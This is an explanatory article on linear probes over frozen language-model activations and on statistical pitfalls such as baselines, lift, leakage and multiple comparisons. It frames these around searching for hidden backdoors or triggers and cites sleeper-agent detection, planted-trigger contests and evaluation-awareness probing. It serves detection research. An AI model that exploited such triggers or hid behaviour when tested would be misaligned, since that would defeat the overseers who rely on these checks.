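# Linear probes on frozen model activations: detecting categories, and when probe lift is not evidence of a hidden feature

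## What a linear probe on frozen activations is

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. The investigator trains only the probe and leaves the network's weights unchanged. For a language model, the label usually describes the prompt, such as "mathematics question" or "request for malware". If the probe predicts the label well on prompts outside its training set, the activations carry information about that label in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

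Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell almost without reversal from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Language-model developers now use probes in live products. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to flag prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind drew on their findings when it put such probes into Gemini. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic used a probe to estimate how often its model Claude Mythos represented its situation as a test, and got figures between 8% and 17%.

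Some investigators use probes to look for a behaviour that somebody has hidden in a model. They write prompts in many categories, train one yes/no probe per category, and treat an unusually good score as a lead. The strength of the lead depends on what the probe reads and what its score is compared with.

### From a prompt to one vector

A language model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It swaps each token for a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers that goes by the name of the token's embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, or blocks. A block does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result, as the formula in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) makes plain:

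hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + blockₗ(hₗ₋₁)

Here h₀ is the embedding and hₗ is the vector after layer l. The running sum is the residual stream, an idea the Bau Lab credits in its course notes to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each block has two parts that add to the stream. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the prompt, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Because the stream is a sum, the original word's embedding remains a term in it at every depth unless a later block cancels it.

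The quantities are large. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 50 tokens therefore produces 1,600 vectors, or about six and a half million numbers, and a plain linear probe needs one vector per prompt. The investigator has to pick a layer and then either pick a token position or combine the positions, which is called pooling. The result is the prompt's activation vector. (Some write-ups call this an embedding too, which invites confusion with h₀.)

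Probes commonly read the last token. In these models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that the last token separated the labels better than max pooling, which keeps the largest value over all tokens, for both concepts and in all three models tested. But if questions in one category end with a question mark and requests in another end with a full stop, the last-token vectors differ before the model has computed anything about the subject. A fixed ending, such as the marker that opens the model's turn in a chat, removes that particular difference.

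Averaging over tokens uses every position but dilutes a signal that appears in only a few. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, built probes to catch requests for biological weapons and found that averaging did badly on long inputs, where the dangerous passage may be a tiny fraction of the text. Their averaged probe did worse than the smallest standalone classifier they tried. Two variants did much better: one scores every token, smooths the scores with a moving average and takes the peak, and the other appends a question about whether the input is harmful and reads the last token of that question. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, also report that a mean over normalised token vectors was substantially worse than the last token alone.

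Researchers choose the layer by trial, usually starting near the middle of the model. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer in advance, about 0.44 of the way through the model, which is layer 14 of 32 in two of their models. When they then checked ten depths, the AUROC at the chosen layer was within 0.004 of the best, on average over their concepts. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Others train a probe at every layer. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes a stacked version, in which a second classifier combines the scores of 31 probes for Llama-3.1-8B and 59 for Gemma-4-31B-it.

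### The probe and its training

Write h for the activation vector of a prompt. The probe has one weight for each entry of h, collected in a vector w, and a single extra number b. It computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w·h means multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up the products, and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take an artificially short vector h = (2, −1, 0.5) with weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5. The sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, and the sigmoid of 0.6 is about 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5 the probe answers yes.

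Training consists in finding w and b. The standard method is regularised logistic regression, which *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) states in full as the minimisation of

−(1/N) Σ log p(correct label) + α‖w‖²

over N training examples. The left-hand term shrinks as the probe gives more probability to the correct labels. The right-hand term penalises large weights, and the experimenter tunes its strength α on examples that serve neither for training nor for the final test. The problem is convex, which means that the training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

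The penalty is there because the probe has so many weights. With 4,096 weights and 400 training prompts, some choice of w will almost always split the training prompts perfectly, even if the labels were random. Alain and Bengio warned that measurements from such a probe would be "entirely meaningless". The standard precautions are to use a strong penalty and to score the probe only on held-out prompts. Tillman and Mossing got their best results on raw activations with a very heavy penalty (C = 0.001 in scikit-learn, where a smaller C means a heavier penalty).

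A probe's direction can also be computed without optimisation, by taking the average activation vector of the prompts in the category and subtracting the average for the other prompts: Δ = μ₁ − μ₀. A new prompt with activation vector h then gets the score Δ·h. The averages can come from very little data. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* describes a 2024 experiment in which a detector's direction came from the difference between activations on two nearly identical texts, where a question about doing something dangerous is answered yes in one and no in the other.

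Difference of means and logistic regression can disagree because Δ ignores how widely the prompts scatter within each class. Suppose the two classes differ by 2 units along one axis, where each class has a standard deviation of 10, and by 1 unit along a second axis, where the standard deviation is 0.5. The mean difference gives the first axis twice the weight of the second, even though the first is much noisier. The classical Fisher discriminant, when the axes are uncorrelated, divides each difference by the variance. This gives weights of 2/100 and 1/0.25, so the second axis gets 200 times the weight of the first. Sadeghi and Becker point out that logistic regression has the same direction as the discriminant in the ideal case where both classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. With fewer prompts than dimensions, the discriminant has no exact solution, so they use (S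 + λI)⁻¹Δ, where S is the within-class covariance matrix and I is the identity matrix. When λ is large, this direction is close to that of Δ.

### Why the model stays frozen and the classifier stays simple

Researchers freeze the model's weights so that the probe's score describes the model under investigation. If the probe's training error flowed back into the model, the weights would shift until the category became easy to read, and a good score would describe the altered model instead. Alain and Bengio explicitly block that flow. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) also keeps the model's weights fixed during probe training and measures accuracy on held-out trials.

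A simple classifier is useful because its success is evidence about the form in which the activations hold the category. The model computes its activations from the prompt, so no layer can hold more information about the category than the text does, and a sufficiently powerful classifier could recover the category from the tokens alone. The layers change how accessible that information is. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the same picture. The dump contains at least as much information, but nobody could recognize the lion from it in time to run. A linear probe can do little computation of its own, whereas a large network may do the sorting itself. *Probes and Validity*, a set of online notes, describes how this can show up in the results. As the probe grows, its raw score can stay high while its advantage over its score on a task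 with arbitrary labels collapses.

Because a linear probe is so simple, it can miss information that is present in the activations. *Solving the BlueDot puzzle*, a forum post, describes a small text classifier that places texts with positive sentiment on a circle of radius 1 and all others at its centre. Both groups have the same average, so the mean difference is zero and no straight boundary separates them, although distance from the centre separates them perfectly. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a category.

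### A category sweep

An investigator searching for a specially treated category repeats this measurement many times, for example across ten categories and the 32 layers of a model.

1. Write or collect prompts for each category, for instance 200 mathematics questions, 200 requests for recipes and so on up to 2,000 prompts.
2. Run every prompt through the frozen model once and save one activation vector per layer, 64,000 in all.
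3. For each category and each layer, train a one-versus-rest probe, in which prompts from the category have the label 1 and the other nine categories, pooled together, have the label 0. This makes 320 probes. Hold back some of the prompts for testing.
4. Rank the categories by lift, which is held-out accuracy minus a baseline, in percentage points.
5. Examine the categories at the top: read the prompts, rewrite them, and look for odd answers from the model.

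Steps 3 and 4 take little compute because the model produces the vectors anyway. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of running their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of using a language model as the classifier.

Tillman and Mossing's work for OpenAI used a method close to a sweep. They had 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for several kinds of restricted content, trained separate yes/no probes for harassment and for violence, balanced the positives and negatives in training, and kept the same test set throughout. But their aim was to detect the content, so they had no reason to ask whether the model treats harassment in some unusual way, and a detection score would not have shown whether it does.

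The ranking depends heavily on the investigator's choices. A category's score depends on the other categories in the pool, because mathematics is easier to tell from recipes and poems than from physics. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) reports probes for genres of text that reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms) of 0.98 on a synthetic collection and 0.71 on CORE, a collection with more genres and, the researchers suspect, more similar ones. The choice of layer also matters, since picking the best of 32 layers by test accuracy uses the test set to make the choice and can inflate the reported accuracy. Some category will also rank first whether or not anyone has tampered with the model.

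### What a high score may support

A trigger is an input pattern that a model has been trained to respond to with a special behaviour, and a backdoor is the trigger together with that behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. One trigger in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The behaviour need not be malicious. The trading firm Jane Street released models with planted triggers as a public contest, and in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* an entrant recounts asking the small warm-up model for the digits of pi and getting the golden ratio. A sweep with a category for mathematics might well have included that request, along with many unrelated prompts.

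Investigators may take a high score for such a category as support for any of three claims, and the claims need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the category can be read from the activations. Held-out accuracy above a proper baseline supports this. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), a study of 28 emotion labels in seven models, concludes only that the labels are linearly recoverable, because the choice of layer was not fully separate from the test data. Categories can very often be read from activations. A model that continues both recipes and proofs benefits from distinguishing them, but the difference may be only in layout, as the title of *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) indicates.

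A score from a single model cannot establish the stronger claim that the model represents the category differently from a comparable one. The investigator has to run the same prompts through both the suspect model and a reference model that is as similar as possible but lacks the suspected training. *Activation Oracles* (2025) subtracts a base model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version on identical text, so the difference reflects the fine-tuning. Even then, the comparison does not establish what caused the difference. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that a base model and its instruction-tuned version diverge on politically sensitive Chinese topics, which a Llama-2 pair did not. Ordinary post-training could have the same effect, and the researchers decline to infer that anybody installed the divergence deliberately.

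Whether the model's behaviour depends on what the probe reads is a separate question, and testing it requires changing the activations and observing the output. Information can be present in the residual stream without affecting the answer. In one study, probes identified a hidden concept almost perfectly in models fine-tuned around it, even while the models worked on unrelated tasks. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) presents this result as a lasting trace of the fine-tuning, and explicitly not as a sign that the concept helped with those tasks. Sadeghi and Becker found that in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best reads truthfulness or sentiment is not the one that most changes the model's behaviour.

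A trigger claim combines both of the stronger claims, that training gave this model a response that an otherwise similar model lacks and that the input pattern sets off that response. A high score for mathematics prompts shows only that the model's activations distinguish mathematics from the other categories in the pool, which would very likely also be true of an unmodified model.

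## How baseline and lift are calculated

If 95% of the test prompts have the same label, a rule that gives every prompt that label is right 95% of the time without looking at a single activation. The accuracy of this rule is the majority baseline. Lift is the amount by which the probe beats it on held-out prompts:

lift = accuracy − baseline

The investigator should choose the label the baseline always predicts before looking at the test data. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that call external tools, uses the most frequent class in its training data and scores that constant prediction on separate validation data.

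### An invented example with 400 prompts

In a hypothetical example, an investigator has 8 categories of 50 prompts each and trains a one-versus-rest probe for mathematics, so 50 prompts are labeled yes and 350 are labeled no. Always answering no would be right for 350 of the 400 prompts, so the baseline is 87.5%. The investigator uses five-fold cross-validation, dividing the prompts into five parts, training a probe on four and testing it on the fifth, and rotating until every prompt has had one prediction from a probe that did not train on it. The probes get 20 of the 400 prompts wrong, so the accuracy is 95% and the lift is 95 − 87.5 = 7.5 percentage points.

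That looks small, but even a perfect probe could only have gained 12.5 points. The greatest possible lift is always 1 − baseline, which suggests dividing by it:

normalised lift = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Here the result is 0.075/0.125 = 0.60, which means the probe makes 60% fewer errors than the constant answer (20 instead of 50). A value of 1 means the probe makes no errors, 0 means it does no better than the constant answer, and a negative value means it does worse.

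Raw lifts are not comparable when the classes are balanced differently, and the balance can differ even between two labels on the same texts. Tillman and Mossing tested their probes on 522 passages, of which 149 contained harassment and 222 contained violence. The majority baselines are therefore 71.5% for harassment and 57.5% for violence. A harassment probe could exceed its baseline by at most 28.5 percentage points, and a violence probe by at most 42.5.

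Normalised lift removes the ceiling but still depends on the balance. Suppose a probe is right about 90% of the prompts inside its category and about 90% of those outside it, and the investigator spreads 400 prompts over different numbers of categories:

| Design | Baseline | Greatest possible lift | Actual lift | Normalised lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 categories of 200 | 50% | 50 points | 40 points | 0.80 |
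| 8 categories of 50 | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 2.5 points | 0.20 |
| 20 categories of 20 | 95% | 5 points | −5 points | −1.00 |

The probe separates the classes equally well in every row. But with 20 categories, 380 prompts fall outside the target category, and misclassifying a tenth of them produces 38 false positives, while there are only 20 positives to find. Ranking categories of different sizes by lift, normalised or not, will partly rank them by size.

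A probe with negative lift can separate its classes better than one with positive lift. One probe in *PRISM* had an accuracy of 93.83%, where always guessing the more common class scored 99.92%, a lift of about −6 points. Another had 73.39% against 67.49%, a lift of about +6. But averaged over the two classes, the first probe's accuracy was 96.91% and the second's was 73.66%. *PRISM* gave the rare class extra weight in training, which makes a probe produce more false positives, and these greatly lower plain accuracy when almost every example is a negative.

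The number of training prompts also affects probe accuracy. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a ten-way emotion probe rose from 58.7% with 80 training examples per emotion to 63.6% with 320, so a category with more prompts has an advantage. The choice of baseline can matter far more. Guessing would score 10% on the same task, but a classifier that saw only the text scored 54.6%. Control tasks and reference models provide other baselines, and each tests for something different. The majority baseline is the easiest to compute, but it corrects only for class balance.

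### Missed positives and false alarms

Lift counts missed positives and false alarms equally. Suppose 16 of the 20 errors in the invented example are mathematics prompts that the probe missed and 4 are false alarms. The probe then catches 34 of 50 positives, a recall of 68%, and correctly rejects 346 of 350 negatives, or 98.9%. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates, about 83%. With 4 misses and 16 false alarms instead, recall would be 92% and balanced accuracy about 94%, but lift would still be 7.5 points.

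On a two-class task, a probe that has learned nothing and always predicts the same class scores 50% on balanced accuracy, because it gets all of one class right and none of the other. This holds whatever the mix of classes, so balanced accuracy is a useful check when the classes are unbalanced. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy margins over majority baselines for five labels at each layer of a small Qwen model. The probe that separates refusals from wrong answers also has a balanced accuracy of 0.874 and an AUROC of 0.944 at the best layer, which rules out that it was just predicting "wrong" most of the time. According to the paper, the margins alone overstate how well the activations predict a correct answer, because features of the prompt account for part of them.

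AUROC does not depend on a threshold. In the invented example, there are 50 × 350 = 17,500 possible pairs of one mathematics prompt and one other prompt, and AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the mathematics prompt gets the higher score. It measures how well the probe ranks the prompts, while accuracy and balanced accuracy measure the probe's decisions at a particular threshold.

A probe's best cutoff can change greatly when the wording of the prompts changes. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to predict whether an answer to a medical exam question is correct, and had a language model rewrite the questions and answers in four styles. For Llama-3-8B, the best cutoff was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on text in a patient's words, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04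 on colloquial text. The change of style affected the ranking of answers much less than the scale of the scores. A probe with a cutoff of 0.64 could therefore show almost no lift on colloquial prompts while still ranking correct answers above wrong ones fairly well.

Balanced accuracy and AUROC are better than plain accuracy for ranking categories in a sweep, because neither depends systematically on category size. Plain accuracy is more practical for estimating how often the probe will be wrong on a set of prompts with this particular mix. AUROC does not measure that error rate, and a probe with a high AUROC can still raise more false alarms than an investigator has time to read.

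### How uncertain is the score?

If the 400 predictions are independent, the standard error of the accuracy is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 400) ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 points. The baseline follows from the design and has no error of its own, so the lift of 7.5 points has the same standard error and a 95% interval from about 5.4 to 9.6. Balanced accuracy is noisier, with a standard error of about 3.3 points if 16 of the errors are misses. Half of the score rests on 50 prompts, and one more missed positive lowers it by a full point, whereas it lowers plain accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

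The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but investigators rarely write 400 prompts from scratch. They may write a template such as "Prove that the square root of ___ is irrational" and fill in ten numbers. If the probe gets one of the ten right, it will probably get the others right too, so the ten prompts provide less evidence about its accuracy than ten unrelated ones would.

Suppose each category has 5 templates with 10 prompts each, for a total of 40 templates. In the worst case, the prompts from each template are either all classified correctly or all misclassified. This leaves only 40 independent observations, and the standard error is 3.4 points instead of 1.1. In a milder case, where errors within a template have a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, and the standard error is about 2.1 points.

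The bootstrap can account for this if the investigator resamples whole templates instead of single prompts. It draws many new test sets from the original, with replacement, and records how much the score varies among them. Mishra and colleagues did the equivalent in their study, where each exam question appears once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. They resampled the two versions as a pair, because treating them as independent would have made the intervals too narrow.

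Resampling can fail when a class is very small. In one comparison in *PRISM*, 3,491 of the 10,000 resamples contained only one class, so their balanced accuracy was undefined. A narrow interval from the remaining resamples would have been misleading, and *PRISM* reports the failures separately.

### Why accuracy on the training prompts is worthless

Counting equations shows why a probe with thousands of weights can fit even random labels perfectly. A probe on d-dimensional vectors has d weights and the number b, which makes d + 1 adjustable numbers. Suppose the investigator wants

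w·hᵢ + b = +1 for every yes and −1 for every no.

With N training prompts, this is a system of N linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. If N is at most d + 1 and the equations' left-hand sides are linearly independent, the system has an exact solution for any pattern of +1 and −1 labels, including a random one. DeepSeek-V3 has a residual stream of 7,168 numbers, so 400 prompts give 400 equations in 7,169 unknowns, and an unpenalised probe can reach 100% training accuracy whatever the labels.

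No equation is a combination of the others when the points are in general position. For a boundary through the origin, *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) defines general position to mean that every set of d or fewer points is linearly independent. For a boundary in the plane with a free threshold, it means that no three points lie on a line.

Thomas Cover's theorem of 1965 also covers the case where the prompts outnumber the weights. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives the count for a boundary with a threshold: N points in d dimensions have at most

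2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

separable labellings, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Three points in a plane, not on one line, have 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8 separable labellings, which is all of them. For four points the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that no straight line can produce are those that put diagonally opposite corners in the same class.

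The change is abrupt in high dimensions. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* also proves that, once the number of points exceeds twice the dimension by some fixed proportion, the chance that a hyperplane can separate randomly labelled points shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. For DeepSeek-V3, this requires more than about 14,300 prompts, far more than most sweeps contain.

*Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that points outside general position have fewer separable labellings, and activations can be such points. For example, suppose every prompt ends in the same marker and the probe's input is the marker's embedding before any layer has processed it. If the model adds no position signal to its embeddings, all 400 vectors are identical, so no probe can separate them and lift is zero at best. A penalty on large weights also limits how closely a probe can fit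 random labels. Even with these limits, training accuracy is not a fair measure.

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) had only 100 prompts for a probe with 8,192 inputs. The probe predicted whether Llama-3.3-70B would answer a request or ask for clarification, and the model asked for clarification on 42 of the prompts. Jalal-Kamali scored the probe by five-fold cross-validation and chose the penalty strength by a separate, inner cross-validation on each training portion, so no prompt influenced the settings of the probe tested on it.

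A probe trained on random labels performs at chance on held-out prompts, but chance accuracy may not be close to the majority baseline. In the mix of 50 positives and 350 negatives, a probe that answers yes to a random eighth of the prompts has an expected accuracy of 0.125² + 0.875² ≈ 78%, a lift of −9.4 points. A probe that always answers no has a lift of exactly zero. On unbalanced data, a single probe is therefore unlikely to get a clearly positive lift on held-out prompts by luck, provided that those prompts are really new.

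### Keeping each template on one side of the split

A test prompt is not really new if the training set contains prompts from the same template. If the investigator randomly assigns 80% of prompts to training and the rest to testing, a test prompt from a template used for ten prompts will on average have about seven of the other nine in the training set. A probe can then score well by recognising the template, even if it could not recognise a mathematics question in any other wording.

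A grouped split puts all prompts from one template in either the training set or the test set. In the design with five templates per category, the investigator can hold out one template from each category in turn. The same rule applies to paraphrases, translations and multiple answers to one question. To test hallucination detection, Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each question and ensured that no question appeared in both sets.

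Mishra and colleagues trained probes on textbook prose and measured how much AUROC dropped on other styles. In an earlier version of their evaluation, the test data for those styles included rewrites of training questions, and the average drop was 0.053. When all the test questions were new, it was 0.095. The overlap had hidden nearly half of the drop, even though no test text was identical to a training text.

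Overlap between the training and test prompts can also lower a score. Suppose two prompts differ by one word and have opposite labels, and one is in the training set while the other is in the test set. Their activation vectors are probably very close, so the probe is likely to give the test prompt the training prompt's label, which is wrong. A score well below chance on balanced data is often a sign of this.

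Grouped splits prevent the probe from gaining accuracy by recognizing individual templates, but it can still use surface features that all of a category's templates share. For example, if all five mathematics templates end in a question mark and no other template does, the probe can identify the held-out mathematics template by its question mark.

### The best of 480 probes

Even with a clean split, the best score in a large search tends to overstate that probe's true accuracy. With 8 categories and 60 layers, the investigator trains 8 × 60 = 480 probes and looks at the best one. Suppose every probe has a true accuracy of 95%, so that no category or layer is special. Test scores will still scatter around 95%. If the 480 scores were independent, the best probe would typically make about 8 errors instead of 20 and score 98%. Its measured lift would be 10.5 points when its true lift is 7.5,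 and the investigator would start reading prompts from a category that stood out only by chance.

Scores from neighbouring layers are strongly dependent, because each layer only adds to a running sum. If all 60 layers gave the same predictions for a category, there would be only eight independent scores, and the best would be around 96.5%. The real inflation will usually lie between this case and the one where all scores are independent. For the same reason, high scores across many adjacent layers are less reassuring than they look, because a category whose test prompts happen to be easy will score well at many of them.

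Choosing the best of many probes also inflates AUROC, even when the probes have learned nothing. With 50 positives and 350 negatives, the standard error of a useless probe's AUROC is about 0.044, and the best of 480 independent ones would reach about 0.63. Mishra and colleagues found much the same when they retrained their probes on shuffled labels. The average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but the best layer for one model and style reached 0.622. Their main results also report the best layer for each model and style, chosen on the test data. When they instead chose one layer per model using only textbook data, the drop in AUROC on the other styles grew from 0.095 to 0.160.

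In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers, to find out whether Llama-3.3-70B represents the difference between a test and real use. For each dataset, they picked the layer with the highest AUROC on a set of test questions and reported the AUROC on that same set. The six scores ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. For one of the selected probes, they also tried random directions at the same layer, which scored 0.517. The best random direction across all 80 layers would have been a fairer comparison, because the probe was also the best of 80. Choosing the best layer probably does not explain a score of 0.829, but it could easily have changed the order of two other probes that scored 0.795 and 0.794.

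One remedy is to choose the category and layer on one set of prompts and report the score on another, though this leaves fewer prompts for each step. It also helps to report how many layers score about as well as the best one. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* does this, and for one of its five labels those layers span almost the whole network, so the position of the peak is uninformative.

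### Repeating the search on shuffled labels

A permutation test uses all the prompts and allows for the search directly. For the sweep over 480 probes it goes as follows:

1. Run the whole sweep with the real labels and record the highest score.
2. Shuffle the category labels among the 400 prompts, so that each category still has 50 prompts but they no longer have anything in common.
3. Train and test all 480 probes again, with the same folds and the same way of choosing the penalty, and record the highest score.
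4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the highest shuffled score is at least as high as the real one.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, writes the resulting p-value as

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the real score) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If 3 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real score, p is (3 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.004. The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements, so p is never zero.

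Step 3 has to take the maximum over the same 480 probes as step 1. For each layer, Jalal-Kamali repeated the entire fitting procedure on 200 shuffles and compared the real accuracy with the accuracies from that layer's shuffles. From layer 16 onward, the real accuracy was higher than all 200, which gives p = 1/201 ≈ 0.005, the lowest value that 200 shuffles allow. These p-values are valid for a layer chosen in advance, but they don't account for picking the best of the 20 layers he probed. A lucky pick is an unlikely explanation, though, because balanced accuracy was between 0.83 and 0.87 at every probed layer from 36 to 76.

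If each template belongs to one category, the investigator should shuffle labels between whole templates. Shuffling single prompts gives prompts from the same template different labels. The shuffled scores then vary less than they would in a fair comparison, so the real score looks more exceptional than it is.

Keeping the fitted probe and resampling only the test prompts is much faster than refitting the probe, but it leaves out the variation that comes from training. Braun compared the two approaches on simulated activations in which there was nothing to find. At a nominal error rate of 5%, the test that refitted the probe gave false positives in 2 to 2.5% of cases, while resampling with a fixed probe did so in up to 8.7%.

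A thousand shuffles of the sweep with five folds would take 2.4 million logistic regressions. Braun speeds up refitting by using ridge regression, which fits the labels +1 and −1 by least squares with a penalty on large weights. With a fixed penalty, its held-out predictions are a matrix multiplied by the list of labels, and the matrix depends only on the activations and the folds. The investigator can therefore compute the matrix once per layer and reuse it for all eight categories and every shuffle. For a 24-layer model with 1,000 items in each of two classes, Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles would take seconds on a laptop.

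A low p-value can be misleading if the score uses a poor baseline. Braun first used the highest excess over a trained baseline classifier as the score, but abandoned it after simulations. The test's false alarm rate was 3% when the classifier had 96 input features and 99% when it had 1,200. The larger set of features made the classifier harder to train, so its accuracy fell from about 65% to 57%, and the probe's advantage over it grew even though the probe had not changed. The majority baseline avoids this problem because it has no weights to train.

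The permutation test can also reject only the very weak hypothesis that the labels have no connection with the activations. Almost every category in a sweep would pass the test, because the prompts themselves differ.

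## Why the text of the prompts can produce lift

In the invented example, a probe for mathematics got 95% of 400 prompts right, while always answering "no" got 87.5% right. Suppose that 40 of the 50 mathematics prompts contain a digit, and that only 10 of the other 350 do. The rule "answer yes if the prompt contains a digit" then misses 10 mathematics prompts and wrongly flags 10 others, so it gets 380 of the 400 prompts right. That is 95%, the same 7.5-point lift as the probe, without using a language model.

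The problem doesn't show up in the usual scores. The digit rule would easily pass a permutation test, and its balanced accuracy is about 89%, compared with 83% for the probe that missed 16 positives.

A quick first check is to look at which prompts the probe gets wrong. A probe that used only digits would fail on exactly the 20 prompts where the digit and the subject disagree. If most of the actual probe's errors are on other prompts, it uses something else, though that may still be a feature of the wording.

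### A limit on what activations can contain

X is the text of a prompt, H is its activation vector and Y is its label. The mutual information I(Y;X) is the average number of bits by which knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the label. In the example, one prompt in eight is about mathematics, so the uncertainty about the label is 0.54 bits per prompt. The investigator labelled the prompts by reading them, so knowing the text removes all of this uncertainty. Knowing only whether the prompt contains a digit removes 0.29 bits, a little over half.

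A frozen model computes H from X by a fixed procedure. Anyone who has the text and the weights can work out the activations, so having both X and H is worth exactly as much as having X. It also can't be worth less than having H alone. This gives

I(Y;H) ≤ I(Y;X,H) = I(Y;X)

which is a case of the data-processing inequality. It holds for every layer of every model, whether or not somebody has tampered with it. A backdoor changes the procedure that turns X into H, but it cannot put information about a prompt's category into H that the prompt did not contain.

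*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applied this argument to probes for grammar. It showed that the vectors BERT, an early language model, computes for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence does, assuming that different sentences always get different vectors. Under that assumption, one can in principle recover the sentence from its vectors.

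Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this assumption for GPT-type models with a single vector per prompt. With randomly initialised weights and any finite number of gradient-descent steps, two different prompts have different last-token vectors with probability one. This guarantee does not cover some deliberate design choices, such as rounding the weights to a few bits. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. Their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from the vectors at all positions of one layer.

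The last-token vector contains information about the category, as well as the prompt's length, template and punctuation. Activations contain information about practically any category that a person can recognise from the text, so an investigator needs no experiment to establish this for any one of them.

### Information that a linear probe can use

Pimentel and colleagues argued that if probing means estimating mutual information, there is no reason to prefer simple probes, because the most accurate probe gives the tightest estimate. Under that definition, a perfect probe would only measure a property of the language. They allowed for another reading, in which a model makes information easier to extract, but they knew of almost no attempt to define ease of extraction.

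Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied a definition. They fix a family V of predictors, for example all linear probes, and define the usable information from X to Y as

I_V(X → Y) = (lowest average loss in V without X) − (lowest average loss in V with X)

where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, computation can increase it. Their example is an encrypted message. Shannon's theory treats the ciphertext as being as informative as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from it until somebody else has.

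In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues used this idea to answer Pimentel and colleagues. Giving every sentence its own serial number preserves all the information in the sentence, but the number is useless to a simple classifier, while BERT's vector is useful. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that probing should not try to estimate mutual information.

This reply seems right, and it makes probe accuracy meaningful again. A linear probe's accuracy reflects how the model has arranged its vectors, so it can differ between layers and models even when the total information is the same. But a digit in the prompt is also easy to read from the activations, so all of the usable information about mathematics could come from the digit. The layers may even make such a cue easier to read than it was in the text. "37" and "412" are different strings, but a model that has learned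 how numbers behave may give them similar vectors, so a probe can detect both with one direction. Usable information also doesn't show why the model arranged its vectors as it did.

How much information a linear classifier can use from a text also depends on how the text is encoded. It gets little from a list of character codes, more from word counts, and much more from vectors computed by a second language model. Every text-only baseline therefore involves a choice about what to count as surface features.

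### How wording and format reach the vector

When people write or collect the prompts for each category separately, the categories tend to differ in more than their subject. The table lists the main structural cues, with invented examples.

| Cue | Example | Route into the activation vector |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Mathematics prompts have 60 tokens, the others 20 | The last token sits at a later position. In an average, each single token has a smaller share |
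| Template | "Solve the following problem" precedes every question | The same embeddings enter every average, and attention carries their content to the last token |
| Opening words | One category starts with "How", another with "Write" | Every later position can attend to the first words |
| Punctuation | Questions end with a question mark | A last-token probe may read the vector of the mark itself |
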